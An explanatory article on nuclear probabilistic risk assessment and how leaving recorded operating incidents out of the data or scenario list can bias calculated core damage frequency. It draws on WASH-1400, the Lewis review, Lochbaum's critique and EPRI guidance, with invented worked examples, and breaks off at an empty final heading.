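# Omission of Recorded Operating Incidents from Probabilistic Risk Assessments

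## What is a probabilistic risk assessment, and where do recorded incidents enter it?

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that estimates how often a complex system will fail badly. Analysts break a severe accident into smaller events, such as a power cut, a pump that does not start or a missed step in a procedure. They give each event a probability or a frequency and combine them. The method was developed mainly in the nuclear power industry, and engineers outside the United States usually call it probabilistic safety assessment. Much of the model's input comes from operating experience, which is the record of failures, incidents, tests and hours of operation in service. If that record omits an incident, or the analysts modelled no accident like it, the estimate can be too low.

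Analysts use a PRA to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it happens. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the Fukushima accident, gives the formal version that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. They define risk as a set of triplets,

R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c

where S is a scenario, L its likelihood (with the uncertainty about it) and X its consequence. The small c stands for "complete": the set should hold all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. Nothing in the arithmetic checks whether it does.

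Nuclear PRAs come in three levels. Level 1 stops at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 goes on to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to deaths, injuries and economic loss. Level 1 usually produces the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year.

### Why assemble a frequency instead of counting accidents?

The quickest way to estimate a failure rate for ordinary machinery is to count the failures and divide by the time in service. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for that. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975 (usually cited by its report number, WASH-1400), there had been no core melt in a commercial reactor to count. A few hundred reactor-years without a melt could only set an upper limit on the frequency. Norman Rasmussen's team therefore used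 a framework that Farmer had proposed in 1967 to build the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant. The study estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Counting accidents is still hard, even though several have now been recorded. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), the NRC's reply to critics of PRA after Fukushima, collected estimates that divide the number of core damage accidents worldwide by the number of reactor-years. These range from about 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, and much of the spread comes from decisions about what to count. The highest estimate comes from counting the three damaged Fukushima reactors as three independent accidents in 1,900 reactor-years of broadly similar boiling-water reactors. US light-water reactors had one accident,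 Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, which gives roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90 percent range from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴.

Such a count also treats all the reactors in it as interchangeable, over decades in which operators rebuilt equipment and rewrote procedures. Siu and colleagues think this assumption fails for whole plants and holds approximately for components. That is most of the case for PRA. Nobody has seen enough core melts to learn their rate, but the industry has seen a great many diesel generators start or fail to start. A PRA moves the counting down to where there is something to count. In exchange, somebody has to write down the logic that leads from a failed diesel to a damaged core, and get it right. (The same authors allow that a large gap between the world count and the PRA figures should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.)

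WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism. After letters from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis and including both past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but its execution defective, with thin data, doubtful statistics and calculations that outsiders could hardly follow. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error band, a factor of five, was too narrow. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares their report with reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, argues that the figures were most likely pessimistic and at worst optimistic by a factor of less than four.

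The review group also asked that analysts add new reactor-years and recorded failures to the calculation "in a formal and continuing manner", and that they run important new accident sequences and warning incidents through the same analysis as they appeared. Both requests appear in the body of its report but not in its list of recommendations. The Three Mile Island accident happened six months later, and the NRC's action plan after the accident called for an office to analyse operating data.

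### A small example

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts choose the outcome to prevent and list the disturbances that could start an accident, called initiating events. They estimate how often each one occurs, then work out which further failures would lead from it to that outcome. An event tree maps what may happen after an initiating event, and a fault tree traces the failure of one system back to its causes.

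A hypothetical plant loses its outside power supply an average of 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years, though not at regular intervals. Siu and colleagues use that figure to explain what a frequency is; the other numbers in this example are invented. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and either one can run the cooling. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats.

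The fault tree is used to calculate the probability that both diesels fail. Each fails to start on 2 percent of demands. Separate failures of diesel A and diesel B must both occur to leave the plant without diesel power, so they meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A single cause, such as a bad batch of fuel, can also disable both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure; suppose its probability is 0.001. Either route leaves the plant without diesel power, so the two meet at an OR gate, and their probabilities are small enough to add, giving 0.0014. The crew then fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten.

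| Diesel power | Crew restores power in time | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available (0.9986) | Not needed | Core safe | 0.05 × 0.9986 ≈ 0.05 |
| None (0.0014) | Yes (0.9) | Core safe | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.9 = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| None (0.0014) | No (0.1) | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

This scenario therefore contributes 7 × 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency. Most of that comes from the common cause, without which the figure would be 2 × 10⁻⁶. A real PRA adds up thousands of such sequences. Siu and colleagues gathered recent totals for US plants, which range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

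Analysts can also use the same tree to calculate the probability that an incident that has already happened would have led to core damage. This is called the conditional core damage probability. Suppose the plant loses outside power and the diesels start normally. The probability is 0.0014 × 0.1, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, because it is calculated as if no one yet knew whether the diesels would start. If both diesels had failed and the crew had restored power just in time, it would be 0.1. A precursor is an incident that certain further failures would have turned into a severe accident, and the NRC runs a programme that ranks US precursors by this probability.

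### Five places where the record enters

An incident here means any event in service in which equipment or people departed from what the design or procedures called for, whether or not harm followed. US reactor operators must send the NRC a licensee event report after specified kinds of incident. Brookhaven National Laboratory, in a study of this reporting system, listed its purposes as finding precursors and trends, feeding a reliability database and providing input to PRAs. Operators filed 896 such reports in 1973 and 3,266 in 1977. The NRC attributed the rise mainly to stricter reporting rules and a larger number of running plants, so it does not show that reactors had become less reliable. To calculate an incident rate, an analyst also needs the exposure, meaning the hours, demands, runs or uses over which incidents could have occurred.

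Analysts use recorded incidents most directly to estimate initiating-event frequencies, like the 0.05 above, by dividing the number of losses of power by reactor-years. Operating experience can also lower these estimates. Siu and colleagues note that the frequencies in early PRAs, which came from expert judgment, were higher than the later statistics.

Analysts estimate component failure rates the same way, using starts or running hours as the exposure. Twenty failures in a thousand starts would give the 2 percent in the example. The WASH-1400 team accepted errors of up to a factor of ten in such data, reasoning that it was assessing risk rather than the reliability of particular machines.

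Common-cause parameters are harder to estimate, because records of several components failing together are sparse. In its harshest passage, the Lewis group criticised WASH-1400's estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. The probability of one rod failing was about 10⁻⁴. If rods fail independently, the probability of three failing together is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred causes the other two rods to fail, the probability is 10⁻⁶. WASH-1400 used the geometric mean of the two, 10⁻⁹. The group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher.

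It preferred the NRC staff's estimate, which was based on a single incident. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole rapid-shutdown system inoperable. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ per year. If the system is tested monthly, such a fault goes undetected for two weeks on average, so the system is unavailable about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, which is also the probability that it will be inoperable when needed. This is four to five times WASH-1400's figure. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but it is at least based on an actual failure.

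Analysts rely more on judgment for human error probabilities, such as the crew's one in ten, and weigh training, procedures and the conditions during the event. Records of past errors help only if analysts also know how often crews did the same step correctly. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2000) charged that the PRAs of the time assumed far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

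Finally, an incident can change the list of scenarios itself. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety equipment. WASH-1400, then close to publication, analyzed the fire only briefly. As analysts learned more from it, they developed detailed fire models and built them into the PRAs of the Zion and Indian Point plants. They had to add new branches because the old trees had no fire frequency to correct.

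### Parameters and structure

Siu and colleagues separate the structure of a PRA from its parameters. The structure is the event trees and fault trees that identify possible accidents, and it includes the list of scenarios. The parameters are the numbers attached to those trees, including frequencies, failure rates, common-cause parameters and human error probabilities. Omitting an incident affects the structure quite differently from the parameters.

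Consider a parameter. Analysts commonly start from an industry-wide estimate and update it with the plant's own record, using Bayes' theorem. Say the starting estimate for loss of outside power is worth half an event in ten years, or 0.05 a year. The plant then runs for ten years and loses power once. The updated estimate is

(0.5 + 1) / (10 + 10) = 0.075 per year.

If the analyst omits the incident but still counts the ten years, the estimate becomes 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 per year, and the core damage frequency from this scenario falls from 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. A plant that did worse than average now looks better than average, because the years still count as exposure. Omitting the ten years as well would have left the estimate at 0.05. In either case the scenario remains in the model, so a reviewer who doubts the estimate can triple it and see how the total changes.

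If the model's structure omits a scenario, there is no estimate to adjust. The core damage frequency is a sum over the scenarios in the model, so the omitted one contributes zero, however often it would really occur. The error band around the total does not cover it, and better data on diesel generators will not add it. The PRAs for Fukushima Daiichi estimated a core damage frequency of about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at full power. According to the National Research Council, they covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, so they left out earthquakes and tsunamis. They also modelled each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring unit could supply power.

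Leaving the common-cause branch out of the diesel tree would be a structural gap, while estimating its probability at 0.0001 when the true value is 0.001 would be a parameter error. The two could produce similar totals, but a reader can find only the parameter error by reading the model.

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk from scenarios that the model does not contain. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) lists it beside parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty (doubt about how to represent something that the analysts did include). An earlier NRC draft attributes it to phenomena that nobody has recognised and to factors that people know about but have no agreed method for handling. Analysts also leave scenarios out on purpose because they judge them unimportant, and Siu and colleagues stress that omitting a scenario is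 not a claim that it is impossible.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, and asked whether the omissions could at least double the total risk. Some of them argued from the incident record that unlisted sequences could raise the total by a small multiple at most. Operating experience had set an upper limit on the likelihood of a core melt, and WASH-1400's estimate was less than a factor of a hundred below it. If large unlisted risks existed, their precursors should have begun to appear, and nobody had recognised any, except perhaps Browns Ferry. Another member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown accidents of so complex a machine and be confident that the total was well below that limit. I think the first argument is fair as far as it goes, but it depends on people recording the precursors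 and comparing them with the model. The NRC's guidance also relies partly on monitoring, feedback and corrective action to deal with what a PRA lacks.

### A PRA as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A PRA can supply part of that evidence. An operator might claim that core damage at its plant is rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and cite a calculated frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Accepting that claim also means accepting that the scenario list includes the important accidents and that the failure data fit the plant as it now runs. The calculated frequency cannot establish either point, so the safety case needs separate support for both, and recorded incidents are an obvious source.

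An incident can therefore undermine a safety case while barely changing the PRA's results. If a valve sticks for a reason nobody had thought of, the incident adds one failure to a long count and hardly changes the failure rate, but the safety case may have relied on that kind of sticking being impossible. The NRC never bases a decision on a PRA alone. It also uses engineering analysis and expert panels, and inspectors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. Other safety cases contain no PRA and rely on tests or design margins. If an incident is omitted from one of these, there is no frequency to recalculate, and a reviewer has to work out which claim the incident contradicts.

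## How do recorded incidents get left out?

An incident that somebody noticed and reported can still be left out of the risk model. One modelling assumption can exclude thousands of reports at once, while the rules for counting, filing and searching exclude others one at a time. Most of these omissions have a defensible reason, which is partly why they persist.

### From the report to the model

An assumption can leave out a whole class of incidents, such as failures caused by ageing. Equipment tends to fail often when it is new, seldom in middle life and often again as it wears out. Engineers call the graph of this pattern a bathtub curve. In December 1998, instructors on an NRC training course told the agency's managers that most PRAs assume a constant failure rate, taken from the flat bottom of the curve. Lochbaum's August 2000 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists cites as a counterexample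 a 1986 accident at the Surry plant in Virginia, where an eroded section of pipe broke and the steam killed four workers. An analyst can add that break to a count of pipe breaks, but a model with constant rates cannot make breaks more likely at an older plant.

Other incidents point to accidents that the model does not contain. A Level 1 PRA does not cover trouble in the spent fuel pool, where a plant stores used fuel under water, or a burst tank of radioactive gas. A model can also omit smaller details, such as specific human failings. When researchers at a national laboratory in Idaho analysed 20 operating events, they found that most of the human failings that mattered had no counterpart in the PRAs of the day.

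Counting rules exclude more incidents. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Guidelines for PRA Data Analysis* (EPRI, 2013) gives three criteria for counting an event towards an initiating-event frequency: it included an unplanned reactor trip (a rapid shutdown), it happened while the reactor was critical and producing heat, and the operator described it in a licensee event report. Under these guidelines, analysts should use precursors to look for new initiating events but should generally not count them. These rules are sensible for estimating a frequency, but they mean that an incident that stopped just short of a trip affects the assessment only if somebody reads the report and thinks of a scenario.

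Analysts also drop old data deliberately. EPRI describes a reference plant that had many trips in its early years and few later. The owner had replaced the steam generators in 1984, and from the early 1990s it ran programmes to reduce trips and clear the backlog of repairs. The plant's analysts then left out all data from before 1997. Analysts can also cite a repair or a difference in design as a reason to leave data out.

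Incidents can also be missed because of how they are categorized. Idaho National Laboratory collects and codes reactor operating data for the NRC, as St. Germain (2014) describes in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*. According to EPRI, one NRC study of initiating events coded each trip by the single fault that began it and again by its effects on plant systems, of which there may be several. An analyst who searches by initial fault alone will miss a trip that began with something minor and went on to disable a cooling system. EPRI also gives the example of a plant whose analysts count every trip in which the turbine bypass, which sends steam straight to the condenser, failed as a loss of the condenser. They have no separate category for bypass failures, so a search of the plant's trips for that category will find none.

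Incidents outside the United States can be left out because the NRC calculates its industry-wide initiating-event frequencies from licensee event reports, which only US operators file. EPRI's list of sources for such frequencies includes one international compilation, covering 1982 to 1992. In an early case, WASH-1400 did not use the failed shutdown system in Germany in its control-rod estimate.

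Analysts can also miss relevant incidents by searching only the records from full-power operation. A turbine trip can happen only when the turbine is running, but an electrical bus can fail at any time, so a bus failure during refuelling is evidence about failures at power. EPRI therefore tells analysts to review events from low-power and shutdown periods and to keep those that could also have happened at power.

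Some faults are discovered only after the analysts have finished. In August 1998 the owner of the Big Rock Point plant told the NRC that workers dismantling it had found a severed pipe in the backup shutdown system, which injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail. The system had been useless for 13 to 18 years. Plant owners had submitted their PRAs to the NRC in the early 1990s, years after the pipe broke, and Lochbaum complained that nobody had updated those submissions since.

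Even evidence that reaches the right people may not change the model. After engineers raised concerns about the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC commissioned a PRA of it. The analysts assumed that workers would start to restore cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. The engineers objected, and the NRC answered that the plant's licence required a lower temperature and that workers had training in the licence rules. The engineers then pointed out that the workers had no instruments for reading the temperature. By Lochbaum's account the NRC kept the assumption anyway, which lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100. (He was one of the engineers, so this is one party's version.)

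### Six assumptions and a reply

Lochbaum had worked in the US nuclear industry for nearly 20 years before he joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996. His report attacked the NRC's new policy of letting owners cut back tests and inspections based on PRA results. He argued that those results were too low because the analysts made six assumptions that operating experience contradicted.

A standing panel of experts advises the NRC's commissioners on reactor safety. The panel met Lochbaum's organisation twice and answered him in an October 2000 letter to the NRC's chairman (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*).

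| Assumption | Lochbaum's evidence | The committee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plants meet all NRC requirements | Owners reported between 1,178 and 2,895 violations a year from 1987 to 1997 | Counts mislead without an evaluation of their effect on safety |
| Design and construction are adequate | 3,540 reported design errors, 1985–1994 | About 8% of design-basis violations in 1990, and 1% in 1998, had some safety significance |
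| Equipment does not age | The Surry pipe; more than 100 NRC technical reports on ageing | PRAs generally do not model ageing explicitly, but inspection keeps failure rates at the assumed values |
| Reactor vessels never fail | Yankee Rowe, in Massachusetts, closed in 1992 with an embrittled vessel | Analysts estimate the probability and find it negligible |
| Workers make few serious mistakes | Susquehanna; the 20 operating events | PRAs do model human error, and many experts think they give operators too little credit |
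| Only core damage matters | Spent fuel pools; tanks of radioactive gas | Analysts should assess such accidents too |

The committee was right about the counts. Recording 3,540 design errors in ten years comes to almost one a day, but the United States had just over 100 reactors, so the rate was about three per reactor per year. The total also does not separate an error in a drawing from a pump that could not have worked.

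The committee's percentages come from a draft report by the NRC's research office on violations of the design basis, the requirements that a plant's safety equipment must meet. A violation had "some safety significance" if it could change the core damage frequency by several events per million reactor-years. At a plant whose calculated total is only a few per million, one such violation could double it. These violations were too common to ignore at 8 percent, and 1 percent is much better if the decline was real.

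### Which charges survive?

The criticism that PRAs leave out design errors holds up best, and the main evidence for it came from an NRC official. In January 1999, Lochbaum told the commissioners at a briefing that PRAs took account of failures in active components but not of design failures. Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, asked Ashok Thadani, its director of research, whether this was true. Thadani agreed that risk assessments did not deal with design failures and called this "a recognized weakness". He thought it was unavoidable because a plant either has a design fault or does not, which he said was "not the sort of thing you can deal with in a probabilistic manner". The committee's letter does not mention the exchange.

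Analysts could assign a probability to a design fault, which weakens Thadani's argument. Such a fault does not come and go at random, but analysts do not know whether the plant has one, and they routinely use probabilities to express that kind of uncertainty. They could start from the rate at which inspectors find serious faults across all plants and how long those faults had gone undetected. The NRC staff had treated the German shutdown system this way. The data would be the weak point, because the rate leaves out undiscovered faults and a plant that has corrected many faults may have fewer left.

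Some design faults now enter the data. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts common-cause failures into five groups by cause, including design, and derives separate starting estimates for each. These estimates cover faults that have already disabled several components somewhere. They are less helpful for a fault that would appear only in a severe accident, when the equipment first has to work under the conditions it was designed for.

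The two sides disagree less about ageing than their tone suggests. The committee accepted that PRAs generally do not model ageing explicitly, but argued that inspection programmes keep failure rates steady. Observed failure rates can confirm or refute that claim. But if inspectors miss a way that a part wears out, its actual failure rate will rise while the rate in the PRA stays the same.

Lochbaum was wrong about reactor vessels, at least as he put it. The committee said that analysts do estimate the chance of a vessel failure, and that NRC rules on embrittlement keep the frequency "well below" five per million reactor-years. At a plant whose calculated total is only a few per million, vessel failure is negligible only if its frequency is far below that limit. Later rules make his charge harder to sustain, because the PRA standard that EPRI describes lets analysts drop any initiating event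 with a frequency below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year except vessel rupture.

The case is less clear-cut for human error. The committee rebutted the claim that PRAs assume workers "will not make serious mistakes", which is the wording of one of Lochbaum's headings. In his list of assumptions, he wrote the milder "few serious mistakes", and the committee partly conceded that version. It wrote that some owners had submitted PRAs with very optimistic human error probabilities, though NRC reviewers had spotted them at once, and that human error remained one of the larger sources of uncertainty in the results.

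The charge about violations is the weakest of the six as Lochbaum argued it, because it depends on raw counts. Nine reactors that stayed shut throughout 1997 while their owners repaired safety equipment gave him a better argument. Their PRAs, submitted before that year began, had assumed that the reactors met every requirement. The committee did not address those cases.

The committee fully accepted the criticism about scope. Many PRAs covered only full-power operation and treated fires and shutdown periods less thoroughly, and the committee wanted spent fuel pools assessed as well. It agreed that deficient PRAs existed ("Are there deficient PRAs out there? Yes.") but doubted that the NRC would rely on them. It also acknowledged that Lochbaum had used outdated summaries because the public could not see the current PRAs. This lack of access matters most here because an outsider who cannot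 see the data behind a PRA cannot tell whether the analyst left an incident out or counted it and found that it made little difference.

The committee's best argument was that conventional safety analysis leaves out more than PRA does. Conventional analysis considered a small number of accidents, each with a single failure, and no human error. PRA analysts consider thousands of sequences with several failures in each. Their work had led the NRC to require backup feedwater pumps that start automatically, and had contributed to its rule on the total loss of AC power. Suspending PRA until it was complete, as Lochbaum wanted, would have meant returning to the conventional methods. The committee also thought that so many teams had built PRAs that they were unlikely to have missed any major source of risk. This is less persuasive, because teams that share an assumption will all miss the same thing,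 and Thadani had just named one such assumption.

Lochbaum (2004), in *U.S. Nuclear Plants in the 21st Century*, repeated the charge that the assessments were deficient and blamed them for the NRC's 2001 decision to let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running in an unsafe condition. His blog post *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* (2016) was milder. In 2000 he had denied that a PRA could give meaningful insight even into the relative risks within one plant, but the post explained how PRAs help the NRC decide where to send its inspectors. At a fairly typical pressurised-water reactor, loss of outside power accounted for 39 percent of the core damage frequency, so the diesel generators deserved more attention than the compressed-air system. The post did not return to the six assumptions.

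### When may an analyst leave an incident out?

In 2000 the NRC had neither written nor endorsed a standard for PRAs, so their results varied. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas were built from the same blueprints, and Room 3101 holds electrical equipment at both. But in their PRAs, a flood in that room was ten times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. The committee replied that sister plants often differ in equipment and procedures, but acknowledged that the team of analysts also affects the result and agreed that a standard was necessary.

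The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) endorses, with exceptions, the 2009 edition of a PRA standard from the engineering societies ASME and the American Nuclear Society. The societies have since issued a newer edition (ASME/ANS, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2024). Owners need not follow the NRC's guide if they can justify another method. If they follow it, peer reviewers check the PRA against the standard, and NRC staff skip the in-depth review and focus on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. Whether anyone questions a missing incident may therefore depend on the peer reviewers.

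EPRI's guidelines explain what the standard means for the people who handle the data, and several of its requirements address the omissions above. Analysts must interview plant staff to check for overlooked initiating events, and must document the interviews. They should read the plant's own event reports, look for precursors, and consider events from other operating states unless they can show that these could not happen at power. At sites with several reactors, they should include events that affect more than one unit, such as a loss of off-site power. Out-of-date PRAs are a separate problem. NRC regulations require the holder of a combined licence, which covers both building and running a plant, to upgrade its PRA every four years until the plant permanently closes.

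EPRI allows analysts to exclude data that do not apply to the current plant if they justify the exclusion, for example by citing a change in design or operation. The fewer the data, the stronger the justification must be, because excluding one item from a small data set can change the result a lot. For rare events such as small pipe breaks, EPRI suggests using data from a longer period. It also warns that analysts can easily find reasons to exclude data once they have seen them.

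The rule also applies to favorable records. Peer reviewers faulted one team for not updating its industry-wide estimates where the plant had recorded no failures. As few as 200 to 1,000 demands without a failure could have halved some of those estimates, so the omission made the plant look worse than its record.

EPRI also offers a statistical check, in which the analyst calculates how probable the suspect record would be if the general estimate were right. In one worked example, a failure record as bad as that of a component group called System 4 has a probability of only 0.0017 under an updated estimate, so the analyst should not use that estimate for System 4. Under the original industry-wide estimate, the probability is 0.065, which EPRI does not consider strong enough evidence by itself to reject that estimate. A low probability in such a test is a reason to give System 4 its own estimate,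 but not to delete the failures.

Tests of this kind have little power when events are rare. An NRC study that EPRI quotes looked at ruptures of steam generator tubes, the thin tubes that separate reactor water from the steam side of the plant. There were three ruptures from 1987 to 1993 and none from 1994 to 1997. Had the rate stayed at three in seven years, the expected number in the next four years would have been 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, and the probability of seeing none would have been

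e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18.

So a run of four years without a rupture would happen by chance nearly one time in five. After eight such years the probability drops to about 0.03, which fits the study's estimate that the trend would become statistically significant in 2001. The study suggested engineering reasons for an improvement, including better inspection and the plugging of worn tubes. An analyst in 1997 who wanted to drop the three ruptures would have had to rely on those reasons, because the trend was not yet statistically significant.

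An exclusion is legitimate only if the analyst can show that the cause has gone. Repair alone is not enough, because operators repair nearly every failure in the record, and excluding them all would leave hardly any failure data. A welder could have mended the pipe at Big Rock Point in a day or so, but routine tests had missed the break for 13 years or more, and other plants rely on tests too. If a plant replaces a type of valve throughout, however, the old failures are no longer evidence about the valves now in service. The analyst can drop those failures, provided that the hours the old valves ran are dropped too. The reference plant's decision to start in 1997 meets this condition because it removed the early trips and the early years together. The plant also had identifiable changes to support the decision and plenty of trips from which to judge the trend.

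EPRI's guidance is loosest on ageing. It lets analysts make some exclusions "on a heuristic basis", such as early break-in failures and failures at the end of a component's life. Leaving out end-of-life failures is reasonable if the owner has replaced the worn-out parts. But if similar parts are still in service and getting older, an analyst who removes both kinds of failure keeps only the flat part of the bathtub curve. The data selection then builds in the assumption that Lochbaum complained of.

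## How far can an omission change the calculated risk?

A missing incident can multiply the calculated risk by ten or leave it unchanged, depending on where it would have entered the model. An invented example shows the range. A plant has two emergency pumps, and either one alone can cool the core. The plant needs them 0.1 times a year, or about once a decade, and if both fail the core overheats. Each pump has failed twice in 1,000 demands, so the analysts set its failure probability, p, at 0.002. They have no record of both pumps failing together and simply assume that 5 percent of failures disable both. The probability that the plant has neither pump when it needs one is then about

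p² + 0.05p = 0.000004 + 0.0001 = 1.04 × 10⁻⁴.

At 0.1 demands a year, the accident frequency is 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one accident every 100,000 years. The assumed common cause accounts for 96 percent of that frequency.

### What the missing records add

Suppose a reviewer discovers that the analysts left out six failures of each pump because the plant had filed them as "design errors". Restoring them gives each pump 8 failures in 1,000 demands and raises p to 0.008. The p² term grows sixteenfold but started out very small, while the common-cause term grows fourfold. The sum is now 4.64 × 10⁻⁴, so the accident frequency rises to about 4.5 times its earlier value.

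Suppose instead that those twelve failures never happened, and that the analysts omitted a single event in which both pumps failed to start, among 1,000 demands on the pair. Including that event gives a direct estimate of 0.001 for the probability of common-cause failure, ten times the assumed figure, and raises the calculated accident frequency about tenfold. Omitting this one report therefore has more than twice the effect of omitting the twelve, so counting omitted incidents would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

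An incident can also belong to an accident that the analysts never modelled. Say that debris has blocked the cooling-water intake at a plant of this type once in 500 reactor-years, and that such a blockage has a 1 percent chance of leading to core damage. The missing scenario contributes

(1/500) × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

which roughly triples the total, although no figure for the pumps has changed. This result is only as good as the 1 percent. At 0.1 percent the total would rise by a fifth, and at 10 percent it would rise twentyfold.

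The pumps are only one part of a plant's risk. Siu and colleagues reviewed recent estimates for 61 US reactors and found a median core damage frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The last column below uses that figure as the invented plant's total, including the frequency of the pump accident.

| Correction | Frequency from pumps and intake, per year | Change | Change in plant total |
|---|---|---|---|
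| None | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| Six single failures restored to each pump | 4.64 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 times | 1.7 times |
| The same failures, each weighted 0.1 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 times | 1.07 times |
| One failure of both pumps restored | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Blocked intake added | 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |

A change of 1.7 times in the plant total can matter even if it is small beside the usual uncertainties, because many regulatory decisions depend on the difference between two totals. When an owner proposes a change to a plant, the NRC treats an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as small. Siu and colleagues point out that such a difference is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either total, because both totals come from nearly the same model.

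That protection works for some omissions and fails for others. Suppose the owner wants permission to take one pump out of service for an extra 44 hours a year, or 0.5 percent of the time. During those hours the plant depends on the other pump alone, so the accident frequency increases by

0.1 × 0.005 × (0.002 − 0.000104) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

just under the limit. With the six failures restored, the increase is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly four times the limit. The blocked intake makes no difference here if the pumps play no part in that accident, because it adds the same amount to the totals before and after the change.

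### When somebody has probably fixed the fault

If engineers have since redesigned the part that caused the six failures, an analyst who can show that the cause is gone may drop those failures. Often the analyst can show only that it is probably gone, and can then weight each old failure by the probability that its cause is still present. At a weight of 0.1, the six failures count as 0.6, so each pump has 2.6 failures in 1,000 demands. The accident frequency is then 1.37 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.3 times the original. The 1,000 demands still count in full, since they also tested every other part of the pump.

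The weighted figure is an average of two possible frequencies, 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ if the redesign worked and 4.64 × 10⁻⁵ if it did not. It is not the plant's actual frequency in either case, so a careful analyst would report all three figures.

The result now depends on the weight. Using 0.5 instead of 0.1 would raise the frequency 2.6 times. Later experience can help determine the right weight. Had the fault persisted, it would have caused about six failures per thousand starts, and the chance of 500 starts without a failure would have been about 5 percent. An analyst who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the fault was still there should lower that to about 5 percent after 500 starts without a failure. This works only for faults that an ordinary start would reveal, which excludes the severed pipe at Big Rock Point.

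Weighting can distort the estimate more when records are scarce. If the single event that disabled both pumps is also given a weight of 0.1, it counts as 0.1 failures in 1,000 demands, or a probability of 0.0001. The analysts had assumed this same common-cause probability without any data, so the weighting removes the tenfold correction that the event would have made at full weight.

### When restoring records changes little or lowers the estimate

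Incomplete records often lack successes as well as failures, and a reviewer who searches only for missing failures will overlook cases where the omissions raised the estimate. Suppose the log that held the six failures of each pump also held 4,000 demands that the analysts had not counted. The full record would then be 8 failures in 5,000 demands, which lowers p to 0.0016 and the accident frequency by about a fifth. In general, restoring records lowers an estimate whenever their failure rate is below the rate already in the model.

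The original figure may also have been deliberately pessimistic. Siu and colleagues describe how analysts often work in rounds, first giving every scenario conservative values and then refining only those that look important. If the analysts had given each pump a rough failure probability of 0.01, omitting the six failures would not have made the estimate too low, and using the complete record of 8 in 1,000 would lower it.

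A pessimistic estimate for one accident does not, however, compensate for omitting another. With p at 0.01, the pump accident has a frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the blocked intake would account for a quarter of the combined total, compared with two-thirds when p is 0.002. In its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC warns that conservative modelling can mask other contributors to risk. An owner who relied on the pessimistic model might spend money on the pumps and leave the intake alone.

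Some omissions barely change the total because the equipment contributes little to the risk. If a valve appears only in sequences that contribute 1 percent of the core damage frequency, doubling the frequency of those sequences raises the total by 1 percent. Other apparent omissions are incidents counted elsewhere in the assessment. The analysts might have counted the six design errors under a separate heading for design faults, in which case a reviewer who added them to the pump record would count them twice.

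### How a prior can absorb an incident

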